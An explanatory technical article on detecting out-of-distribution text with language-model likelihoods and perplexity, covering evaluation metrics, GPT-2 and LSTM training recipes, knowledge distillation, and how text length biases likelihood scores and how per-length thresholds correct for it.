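# Detecting out-of-distribution text with language-model likelihoods

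## The detection task and the probabilities a language model gives to text

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as the data a machine-learning system learned from. For text, some detectors use a language model, a program that gives a probability to any piece of writing. The developer trains the model on examples of the text the system should handle, and the detector flags new text that the model gives a low probability.

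A voice assistant that sets alarms and reports the weather may use a classifier to sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as setting an alarm, cancelling one or asking for a forecast. If a user asks it to send Ameena 25 dollars from a Venmo account, the classifier has no intent for payments. It still returns an intent, possibly with a high probability, because its probabilities cover only the intents it has and always add up to one. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, collected about 4,590 requests of this sort, including the Venmo one. They showed annotators five examples of every intent in an existing dataset and asked for sensible English sentences that fit none of those intents. Two other people then checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

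Text from the same source as the training examples is in-distribution (ID), and text from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). In the formal definition from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), the training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, sampled from a distribution p(x, y), and the detector must determine whether a new input x′ was sampled from that distribution too. The definition depends only on where a text comes from, so an OOD text can be fluent and reasonable, and the system may even handle it correctly. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on the sentiment of short film reviews correctly classified 93.8% of new film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses. A single text also doesn't always reveal its source, since "cancel it" could refer to an alarm or to a magazine subscription. Detectors therefore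 produce scores, and no detector can be right about every input.

A system that recognises the payment request as OOD can decline it, ask the user what they meant, pass it to a person or route it to another service. A system that doesn't recognise it may set an unwanted alarm, which is a nuisance, but a medical chatbot that mistakes an unfamiliar disease variant for a familiar one can do serious harm.

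A second classifier trained on OOD examples can detect OOD text very well when the right examples are available. For most of the dataset pairs in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a simple classifier based on word counts separated ID from OOD texts almost perfectly after training on both. But the right examples are hard to collect. Gangal and colleagues point out that OOD is an open class, because users bring slang, rhetorical questions and mixtures of languages, and no finite sample covers everything they will say. The ID data also keep growing as the assistant gains users and intents, so somebody would have to keep collecting OOD examples in proportion. This is why researchers are interested in detectors that learn from ID text alone.

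### From tokens to perplexity

A language model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is an identity that holds for any distribution over sequences, so a model that can predict the next token from the earlier ones already contains a probability for every complete text. (The vocabulary needs an end-of-text token as well, or the probabilities of texts of all lengths would not sum to one.)

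Suppose a model of assistant requests gives "set" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "an" 0.25 after "set", and "alarm" 0.8 after "set an". Ignoring the end token, the probability of "set an alarm" is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.04. For "send money now", the probability might be 0.01 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Products of many small factors soon become too small for a computer to store, so in practice everyone adds logarithms. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

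log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

With natural logarithms this comes to about −3.2 for "set an alarm" and −13.8 for "send money now". Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL(x) = exp( −log p(x) / T )

The alarm request has a perplexity of about 2.9, and the money request has a perplexity of 100. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 candidate tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 100. Dividing by T matters because every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood, so a detector that uses the total is biased toward accepting short inputs.

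Both the negative log-likelihood −log p(x) and perplexity can serve as an OOD score, a number for which higher values mean that the input is more likely OOD. The formula that *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* labels as perplexity lacks the minus sign, so it gives one divided by the usual perplexity, and low values indicate OOD text.

Two kinds of language model recur in this literature. Gangal and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text from left to right, one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far, and learned "gates" control how much of the old summary survives each update. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* used GPT-2, which was trained simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 is a transformer. At each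 step it draws directly on all the earlier tokens in its window, with learned weights for how much each one matters, whereas an LSTM has only its running summary. The experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Both models end each step by computing one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. To score a text, the detector looks up the probability of each token in turn, given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms. This sum is the text's exact log-likelihood under the model. Exact likelihoods aren't available for every kind of generative model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, left generative adversarial networks out of their comparison because evaluating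 the likelihood of such a network was still an open problem.

The probability is exact only under the LSTM or GPT-2 model that computes it, and that model may not match what users say. A model's vocabulary can also limit which words it distinguishes. GPT-2 builds its tokens from bytes, so it can assign a probability to any string. A model whose tokens are whole words usually replaces unknown words with a single placeholder, so "Ameena" and "Venmo" could get the same token.

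### Low probability as a warning sign

The idea of using such numbers to catch unfamiliar inputs is older than either model. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) dealt with neural networks in industry, where operators had no good way to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of errors, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Later work took from him the proposal to fit a density p(x) to the training inputs and refuse a prediction wherever that density is low. (A density is the counterpart, for continuous measurements, of the ordinary probability used for text.) Nalisnick and colleagues explain that where p(x) is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to make a reliable decision. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection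 in Dynamic Systems* (1993) also recommended building a density model of the inputs alongside the classifier, in that case to diagnose faults in machinery.

Why should low density be the right signal? Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, recover the answer from Bishop's own framing, which treats detection as a choice between two sources. Say a fraction α of inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given x is one of them is

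P(OOD | x) = α p(x | OOD) / [ α p(x | OOD) + (1 − α) p(x | ID) ]

The probability that an input x is OOD rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), so no detector can do better than ranking inputs by that ratio. The numerator is unknown because nobody knows what OOD inputs will arrive. Bishop suggested treating it as a constant, which assumes that OOD inputs have equal density everywhere. The ratio then depends on x only through p(x | ID), so the less probable an input is under the ID model, the more likely it is to be OOD.

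The approach depends on that constant, which describes text poorly. People who ask for something beyond what an assistant can do still use sentences, not random strings of tokens. A constant also works only for texts of one fixed length, because there are infinitely many texts of all lengths and equal probabilities for all of them cannot sum to one. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the assumption failed badly on images, where models gave simple pictures from an unfamiliar dataset higher likelihoods than their own training data.

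Still, large language models also tend to assign lower probability to unfamiliar text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how far a statement is from a model's training data. In tests on OLMo, a family of models with a public training corpus, a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with counts of its word sequences in the corpus. This supports using perplexity as a rough gauge across many statements, but a detector needs more than that because it has to judge each input individually.

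The main rival score comes from the classifier itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed looking at the highest class probability the classifier gives an input, the maximum softmax probability or MSP, and taking low values as a sign of OOD input. As an OOD score, with higher meaning more likely OOD, this is

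1 − max p(y | x), with the maximum over the classes y

The two approaches estimate different factors of the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). A language model estimates p(x) and needs only ID text. A classifier estimates p(y | x) and needs labels for that text. Because p(y | x) compares the known classes for a given x and does not directly measure how unusual x is, the assistant can be confident about the payment request. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower confidence than ID inputs, even when both confidences are high. A detector can use this difference because it relies on how the scores rank the inputs.

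### AUROC and FAR95

Accuracy is a bad way to judge a detector. If one request in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report two other measures, illustrated here with six requests and invented perplexities.

| Request | Source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for six | ID | 8 |
| will it rain tomorrow | ID | 12 |
| fix a pot of coffee | OOD | 30 |
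| what goes well with navy blue | OOD | 35 |
| any black ice up by the reservoir | ID | 40 |
| send Ameena money from Venmo | OOD | 200 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. Three OOD and three ID requests make nine pairs. The coffee request and the colour question each outscore two ID requests, and the payment request outscores all three. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

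Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier-confidence method scored 0.95 when the classifier was trained on film reviews and the OOD texts were product reviews. It scored 0.75 when the classifier was trained on fifteen newsgroup topics and the OOD texts came from five others. The score fell to 0.61 when the model was a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and the OOD words came from weblogs, which are close to newspapers in style.

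An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. If the three OOD requests had scored 5, 9 and 20, only three of the nine pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.33. The language model would then typically assign a higher probability to OOD text than to the text it learned from. Negating the score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but the operator would have to know beforehand that the incoming OOD text was of the reversed kind, and negating it would ruin detection of every other kind. One model can meet both kinds of OOD text. In *AP-OOD* (2026), the perplexity of a small model trained on the Pile, a large mixed text corpus, had an AUROC of 0.99 with Twitter text as OOD and 0.48 with a set of reports.

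FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is measured at a single threshold. It is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs, so lower is better. The table has only three OOD requests, so catching 95% means catching all three, which requires a threshold just below 30. At that threshold, the question about black ice, which scores 40, is the only one of the three ID requests wrongly flagged, so FAR95 is 0.33.

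Published FAR95 figures need care because papers disagree about which class to call positive. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs. In the table above, that requires a threshold of 40 or just over, which wrongly accepts both the coffee request and the colour question, so the result is 0.67 instead of 0.33. The AUROC is 0.78 under either convention because it depends only on how many pairs are in the right order.

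## Training the model on in-distribution text and scoring new inputs

Building a likelihood detector takes six steps:

1. The developer collects texts of the kind the system should handle. They need no labels.
2. The developer holds some of these texts out, so that the model never trains on them.
3. A language model learns from the rest. It either starts from random weights (training from scratch) or has already learned from other text and continues its training on the ID texts (fine-tuning).
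4. The developer saves copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity on the held-out texts.
5. The detector computes the log-likelihood or perplexity of each new input under that checkpoint.
6. The detector flags the input if its OOD score is above a threshold.

The threshold should come from held-out texts. Training lowers the model's perplexity on its training texts, so a threshold based on those would flag too many ordinary new requests.

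### Two recipes

Gangal and colleagues trained an LSTM from scratch on 30,521 assistant requests, without using the intent labels. They held out 4,181 more requests for validation and tested on 8,621 others and their 4,590 OOD requests. The data contain about 11,500 distinct words, and the average request is just under seven words long. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity and averaged their results over five random seeds. They report layer sizes for their classifiers (one layer, 300 hidden units and 100-dimensional word vectors), but they don't report the plain language model's layer sizes, learning rate or number of training passes. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose these settings or look in the released code.

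The LSTM recipe scores a request by its total likelihood, with no division by length, so the OOD score is −log p(x).

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the training portion of each ID dataset for one epoch (one pass over the data), with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of eight. The released code, *ood-text-emnlp* by Arora (2021), puts each text on its own line and adds an end-of-text marker. It runs without validation by default, so it uses the model from the end of the epoch instead of selecting a checkpoint.

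The score is the perplexity per token. The code computes ordinary perplexity, while the paper's formula gives its reciprocal. The two rank inputs in opposite orders, so flagging inputs with high perplexity is equivalent to flagging those with a low reciprocal.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −0.69, −1.61 and −3.00, which add up to a log-likelihood of −7.60. The LSTM recipe would use the negative of this, 7.60, as the OOD score. The GPT-2 recipe divides the log-likelihood by four to get a mean of −1.90, which gives a perplexity of exp(1.90), or 6.7. With a perplexity threshold of 20, the detector would accept the text. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would rise to 31.6 and the detector would flag the text.

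Both recipes use left-to-right models. Masked models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, and perplexity isn't well defined for them. To score every token, a detector would have to run the model repeatedly, hiding different tokens each time. In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried hiding some of the tokens in a single run and found the results unsatisfactory.

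In *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022) compared next-token prediction with masked prediction by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on ID text with each objective. In one test, the OOD texts were ID texts with their words shuffled. Shuffling blocks of four words is harder to detect than shuffling single words because it preserves more of the original order. When the blocks grew from one word to four, AUROC fell by 4% for next-token prediction and 11% for masked prediction.

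### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A model learns grammar and common facts in pretraining, so it can then learn the character of the ID text from few examples. Mai and colleagues found that BERT detected OOD text better after fine-tuning on ID text. Part of the improvement may come from how they prepared the data. They lowercased all the text and removed punctuation and very common words, which made it unlike BERT's pretraining text, and fine-tuning let the model adjust. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, argue that pretrained models don't need fine-tuning when the domain changes, but their detectors use distances between embeddings, not likelihoods.

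Pretraining also has a drawback for likelihood detectors. GPT-2 was pretrained on many kinds of web text, possibly including text much like the OOD inputs, so it may still assign those inputs high likelihood after fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch on ID text alone avoids this problem, but Wu and colleagues suggest that it has so little data to learn from that its internal representation of ID text is loose and includes some OOD texts. They trained GPT-2 Small both ways and also combined the two in a third model, described below.

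| ID data | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| Gangal and colleagues' requests | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 20 Newsgroups, mean of six topics | 0.766 | 0.839 | 0.858 |
| AG News, mean of four topics | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.912 |

The figures are AUROCs. For the newsgroups and AG News, each topic in turn was ID and the rest were OOD. Training from scratch beat fine-tuning on every dataset and every topic, even on a newsgroup topic with only 577 training articles (0.850 against 0.833). But on that topic the fine-tuned model raised fewer false alarms, with a FAR95 of 0.56 against 0.64.

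These results don't establish that GPT-2 was trained on the OOD texts, and Wu and colleagues didn't check its training data for them. General fluency could also explain the gap, since a model that predicts all ordinary English well will assign relatively high likelihoods to OOD English too. The comparison also covers only one small model. A model with billions of parameters is unlikely to be trained from scratch on a few thousand requests, so for larger models the practical question is how to correct for the effects of pretraining.

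### Multi-level knowledge distillation

The combined model in the table comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher is GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on the ID text. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights and trains only on ID text. The aim is to pass on what the teacher learned about language in pretraining without showing the student any pretraining data.

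The student imitates the teacher at two levels, which gives the method its name. At the output, it tries to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

L_pred = (1/T) Σᵢ KL( p_teacher(· | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would train the student to differ from the teacher.) The teacher's distribution holds more information than the text itself. After "set an", the text might show only that "alarm" came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "appointment" was plausible and "elephant" was not.

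Inside the network, each layer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. For each token, and for each of the student's layers 3 to 9, the method compares the student's vector h with the teacher's vectors at different layers. The similarity to teacher layer j is

s(j) = −‖ h_student − W_j h_teacher,j ‖

where W_j is a learned matrix that maps the teacher's vector into the student's space. The method picks the two most similar teacher layers and trains the student to move closer to both, with learned weights for the two distances. Averaging over tokens gives a loss L_l for each student layer l, and the full loss is

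L = 0.5 · L_pred + 0.5 · Σ L_l, summed over layers 3 to 9

Wu and colleagues trained the teacher and student for five epochs on most datasets, with texts cut to at most 128 tokens. Training each model took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. After training, only the student is used to score new inputs. The score is the student's average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity and so ranks inputs in the same order as perplexity.

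In an ablation on the film-review sentences, with newsgroup posts, image captions and sentence pairs from two other datasets as OOD text, the full method had an AUROC of 0.980 and a FAR95 of 0.095. Without inner-layer matching, AUROC was 0.971. When the student started from GPT-2's pretrained weights instead of random ones, with the same teacher and training texts, AUROC dropped to 0.941 and FAR95 rose to 0.317. The random start therefore mattered much more than inner-layer matching, and it is also the easiest part to copy.

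The distilled model is often only slightly better than a model trained from scratch. On the requests from Gangal and colleagues, it scored 0.9914 against 0.9910, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. On three of the four AG News topics, an older detector that uses BERT's sentence representations did better than the distilled model. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because text length varies much more in AG News than in their sets of short sentences, which makes perplexity less stable.

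The method also distinguished ChatGPT's answers from those of human experts, with an AUROC of 0.998. ChatGPT's answers served as the ID text because they usually have low perplexity. A perplexity detector can only catch text with higher perplexity than the ID text, so if the human answers had been the ID text, ChatGPT's predictable prose might have scored as more in-distribution than the human writing.

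### Unknown words and subword tokens

In a model with a whole-word vocabulary, the effect of the unknown-word placeholder on the score depends on how the developer prepared the training data. If the developer replaced rare training words with the placeholder, the model learns that it is fairly common, and the unknown name in "send Ameena money" may lower the request's probability only a little. If the placeholder never appeared in training, the model hasn't learned to give it any probability, and a single unfamiliar name or spelling mistake could get an ordinary request flagged.

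GPT-2 needs no placeholder, but it splits rare words into pieces, which affects the average. For example, a request with five common words, each with a probability of 0.2, and one name with a probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 12.1 if each word is one token. If a different tokenizer splits the name into three pieces with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, their product is still 0.001, so the log-likelihood of the request is the same. But the average runs over eight tokens instead of six, and the perplexity falls to 6.5. A perplexity threshold chosen for one model therefore can't carry over to one with a different tokenizer.

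### The first token, long texts and pairs

The first token has no preceding text to predict it from. Arora's code uses it only as context for later tokens and never scores it. In the four-token example, leaving out the first probability lowers the perplexity from 6.7 to 5.8. For seven-word requests, skipping the first token also discards useful evidence, because the opening verb often shows what the user wants.

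The alternative is to put a start marker in front of the text, as Hugging Face's perplexity tool does by default. Hugging Face's GPT-2 configuration uses the same token for the start and end of a text. In Arora's training files, that token appears only at the end of each line, so fine-tuning never teaches the model how ID texts begin after it. A developer who wants to score the first token should also add the marker to the front of the training texts.

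Long texts raise another problem. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, and Hugging Face's tool cuts off everything beyond the model's limit, so an OOD passage late in a long document has no effect on the score. Splitting the document into separate chunks covers all of it, but the model then predicts the start of every chunk without context. A sliding window avoids this by overlapping the chunks and scoring only the tokens that are new in each one. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 19.44 with separate chunks and 16.44 with a window that moved 512 tokens at a time.

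That difference comes entirely from the scoring method, so a detector must score new inputs the same way it scored the held-out texts used to set its threshold. Arora's code moves the window one token at a time, which gives each token as much context as possible but requires running the model once per token. If a text fits in the window, a single run is enough because it gives the same probabilities.

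Some tasks have inputs with two parts. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. Arora's code joins the two with a single space, and the model scores them as one text:

log p(premise, hypothesis) = log p(premise) + log p(hypothesis | premise)

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a premise-hypothesis pair, so a long premise can hide a strange hypothesis. If only the hypothesis matters, a detector can use the premise as context and average over the hypothesis alone. The model also learns the format of the training pairs. If they have a space between their parts and the new inputs have a line break, the unexpected line break will raise the score of every input.

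### How long to train

As a model makes more passes over the same data, it shifts from learning what ID texts have in common to memorising individual texts. This lowers the probability it gives to new requests, so an ordinary request that isn't in the training set starts to look OOD. The sign of this is that perplexity starts to rise on held-out texts while it keeps falling on the training texts. Mai and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 updates but stopped early based on the loss on held-out ID text.

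A fixed number of epochs doesn't offer the same protection, because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of eight, one epoch is about 70 updates for the newsgroup topic with 577 articles and about 3,800 for the 30,521 assistant requests. This may be why Wu and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on the newsgroups and only five on the other datasets. Training for one epoch, as in the GPT-2 recipe, limits memorising, but on a small dataset it may hardly change the pretrained model.

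Held-out perplexity works well for deciding when to stop training, but it is a poor guide to which model to use because it only measures how well a model predicts ID text. A pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on 577 articles almost certainly predicts new articles on the topic better than a GPT-2 trained from scratch on those articles alone, yet the model trained from scratch had the higher AUROC. A developer who chose between them by held-out perplexity would probably pick the one that is worse at separating OOD text from ID text.

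## Why total likelihood favours short inputs

A detector that uses total log-likelihood rather than a per-token average can fail completely when text lengths vary widely, though the choice matters little when every text is about seven words long.

A token's probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero, and no extra token can raise the total. Suppose a model's average negative log-probability on texts from some source is h nats per token (nats are the units that natural logarithms give). A text of T tokens from that source then has roughly

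log p(x) ≈ −h · T

The detector needs to compare texts by h, but T usually varies much more. For example, with invented figures, a detector trained on film reviews might receive a new review of 250 tokens at 3.5 nats each, which has a log-likelihood of −875. An OOD sentence of 20 tokens at 5.5 nats each has a log-likelihood of −110. The sentence is much less probable per token but about 10³³² times more probable as a whole. With −log p(x) as the OOD score, the review scores 875 and the sentence 110, so the detector ranks the review as far more likely to be OOD. At 3.5 nats per token, a review would need 31 tokens or fewer to score below that sentence.

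The model has some information about length, because it also predicts the end-of-text token. A model trained on long reviews learns that they rarely stop after 20 tokens. But the end token adds only one factor to the product. If the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand at that point, the sentence's score would rise by 6.9 nats, which is small compared with the gap of 765 nats.

There are vastly more possible texts of 250 tokens than of 20, so any particular long text is rare, whichever source it comes from. The model's lower likelihoods for long texts are therefore correct. Bishop's constant is wrong because it gives long and short texts the same probability under the OOD source. A realistic p(x | OOD) would also shrink with length, so much of the effect of length would cancel in the ratio.

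### Reversed rankings in practice

An appendix to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares total log-likelihood with perplexity, using IMDB film reviews as ID text and SST-2 film-review sentences as OOD text. The IMDB reviews are full paragraphs, while the SST-2 texts are one or two sentences long. Total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0 and a FAR95 near 1, because it scored almost every OOD sentence as more in-distribution than almost every ID review. Perplexity, which divides the log-likelihood by length, used the same token probabilities and separated the two sets well, with an AUROC of 0.969 and a FAR95 of 0.17.

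Larger models have the same problem. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used posts from 20 Newsgroups as ID text and tested raw likelihood under Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for the smaller one:

| OOD text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0.001 |
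| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 |
| News Category (news items) | 0.014 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.020 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.063 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 |

The larger model scored 0.009 on the film-review sentences and 0.773 on the full reviews. Zhang and colleagues attribute the very low scores to length, since the newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in those sets. They inferred this from the pattern of scores and didn't vary length while holding the source fixed, but the contrast between the two film-review sets is hard to explain otherwise. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether these likelihoods come from the pretrained model or the fine-tuned one, though a length effect this large would appear under either. On the same seven sets, the ratio of the two models' likelihoods separated ID from OOD text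 almost perfectly.

Total likelihood sometimes does better than this. On the assistant requests from Gangal and colleagues, which are generally short, the smaller Llama model's total likelihood scored 0.960.

### What averaging repairs and what it leaves

Dividing by T removes the factor that caused the reversal. In the invented example, the review now has a perplexity of 33 and the OOD sentence one of 245, which is the right order. But averages over short texts are noisier than averages over long ones. If token log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats and are independent, the standard error of their average is

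3 / √T

which is 0.67 nats for 20 tokens and 0.19 for 250. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 nats, halfway between the two sources. An ID review of 250 tokens would have to land more than five standard errors above its expected 3.5 to cross it, which almost never happens. An ID text of 20 tokens needs only 1.5 standard errors, and about 7% of such texts would cross.

Tokens aren't independent. An unfamiliar topic makes many words in a row less predictable, so 20 tokens carry less information than 20 independent draws. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) allows for this by multiplying the token count T by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens gives a ρ of about 0.54, so 20 tokens count as about 11.

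The average itself also depends on length, because a model has little context for the first tokens of a text. Janga and Zhan cut human-written passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews to fixed lengths and scored them with GPT-2. Over the first 10 tokens, the mean log-likelihood per token was −5.48, with a standard deviation of 1.37 between passages. Over the first 200 it was −3.46, with a standard deviation of 0.42. In perplexity, that is a fall from about 240 to 32. (Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of texts, since few of the news articles had 200 tokens.)

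They study detectors of AI-generated text, which flag unusually high likelihood, whereas an OOD detector flags unusually low likelihood. Their log-likelihood detector, with a threshold set on 200-token passages, therefore flagged only 1% of 10-token human passages instead of the intended 5%. An OOD detector would err in the other direction. If it flagged the least likely 5% of the 200-token passages, its threshold would be 4.15 nats, and it would flag about 83% of the 10-token passages, assuming normal distributions with the means and standard deviations above. The wider spread alone would raise the rate to about 31%, and the shift in the mean accounts for the rest of the increase.

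Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence on length in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They scored 2,786 Wikipedia texts with GPT-2 Large. Texts under 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and perplexity became fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one of their examples, a sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3, and the next sentence had 187.9 when scored alone. Together they would have a perplexity of about 107 if context made no difference, but they had 60.6 because the first sentence made the second easier to predict.

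Averaging over tokens can turn a bias towards short texts into a bias towards long ones. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found this reversal in model-generated text. As outputs grew longer, uncertainty based on total probability rose, while perplexity fell. Model output is a special case because generation favours high-probability tokens, but the trends run in the same direction as those in human text.

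Length can't account for both of perplexity's scores on the film reviews. With the long reviews as ID text and the short sentences as OOD, perplexity scored 0.969, and the short texts' lack of context may have helped the detector. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* also reports the swapped pair, where perplexity scored 0.979 even though the extra context in the long OOD reviews should have hurt.

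### One odd phrase in a long text

An average can also hide a short anomaly. If five tokens at 12 nats each appear in a text whose other tokens average 3.5, perplexity rises from 33 to 277 in a 20-token text but only to 39 in a 250-token text, which probably wouldn't trigger an alarm. Somebody who wants to get an odd request past a perplexity detector can therefore surround it with predictable text. Even nonsense padding may work. In an example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words in front of a short Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

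An obvious remedy is to average over a short window, slide the window along the text and keep the highest value:

score(x) = maxᵢ (1/δ) · [ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − … − log p(xᵢ₊δ₋₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ₊δ₋₂) ]

where δ is the window's length in tokens. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes this score for speech, to pick up sudden breaks in the sound. With a window of five tokens, the odd phrase would score 12 in a text of any length.

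The maximum has its own length bias, though, because a longer text has more windows and so more chances for one to score high by accident. If each non-overlapping five-token window of ordinary text had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the windows were independent, a 20-token text would raise a false alarm 4% of the time and a 250-token text 39% of the time. The maximum therefore needs a length correction at least as much as perplexity does.

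### Thresholds for each length

The most direct correction is to compare each input only with ID texts of similar length. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, do this for detectors of AI-generated text. They sort held-out human texts into length bands and set a separate threshold in each. An OOD detector can do the same with held-out ID texts. If a band contains n of them and the target false alarm rate is α, the threshold is the score at position

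⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting up from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 texts and a target of 5%, this is the 190th lowest score. A new ID text is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument doesn't need the scores to follow a normal curve. It does need the new ID texts to come from the same source as the held-out ones.

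Janga and Zhan tested this with three detectors at six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. With a target of 5%, the average false alarm rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% in all 18 cases. A single threshold for inputs of 10 to 100 tokens did worse. For log-likelihood, it gave a false alarm rate of 2.1% at 10 tokens and 8.3% at 100. Length bands therefore need to be narrow for short inputs, where perplexity changes fastest.

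Narrow bands need more held-out text. When Janga and Zhan set the log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages using repeated samples of 100 passages, the false alarm rate mostly fell between 1.9% and 9.8%. With samples of 1,000, the range was 4.2% to 6.4%. A developer with a few hundred ID texts has enough for two or three bands at most.

Vashurin and colleagues use a simpler correction: they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction from the score. For OOD detection, the developer would fit the line on held-out ID texts. The fit uses all the texts at once, but it corrects only the average score at each length, so short texts would still have more variable scores. A straight line also fits poorly if perplexity drops steeply with length at first and then levels off.

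Neither correction adds evidence to a short text. If tokens from the invented sources at 3.5 and 5.5 nats are independent, and the threshold at each length flags 5% of ID texts, the detector would catch nearly all OOD texts of 250 tokens, 91% of those with 20 tokens and 44% of those with five. Janga and Zhan have the detector return "insufficient evidence" for every text of a given length if a test on known positives shows that it catches too few at that length. For an assistant whose requests average seven words, the detector could abstain on most requests, so a score that works better on short texts would be more useful.

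Both corrections also discard the information in length itself. If nearly all ID requests have fewer than 20 words, a 300-word message is suspicious whatever its perplexity. A separate rule for unusual lengths can catch it, and is easier to understand than a length effect mixed into a likelihood.

### Length-matched test sets

If the OOD texts in a benchmark are longer than the ID texts, the benchmark will overstate how well total likelihood detects OOD text, because longer texts tend to have lower total likelihood. If the appendix on film reviews had used the short sentences as ID text, total likelihood would probably have scored very well.

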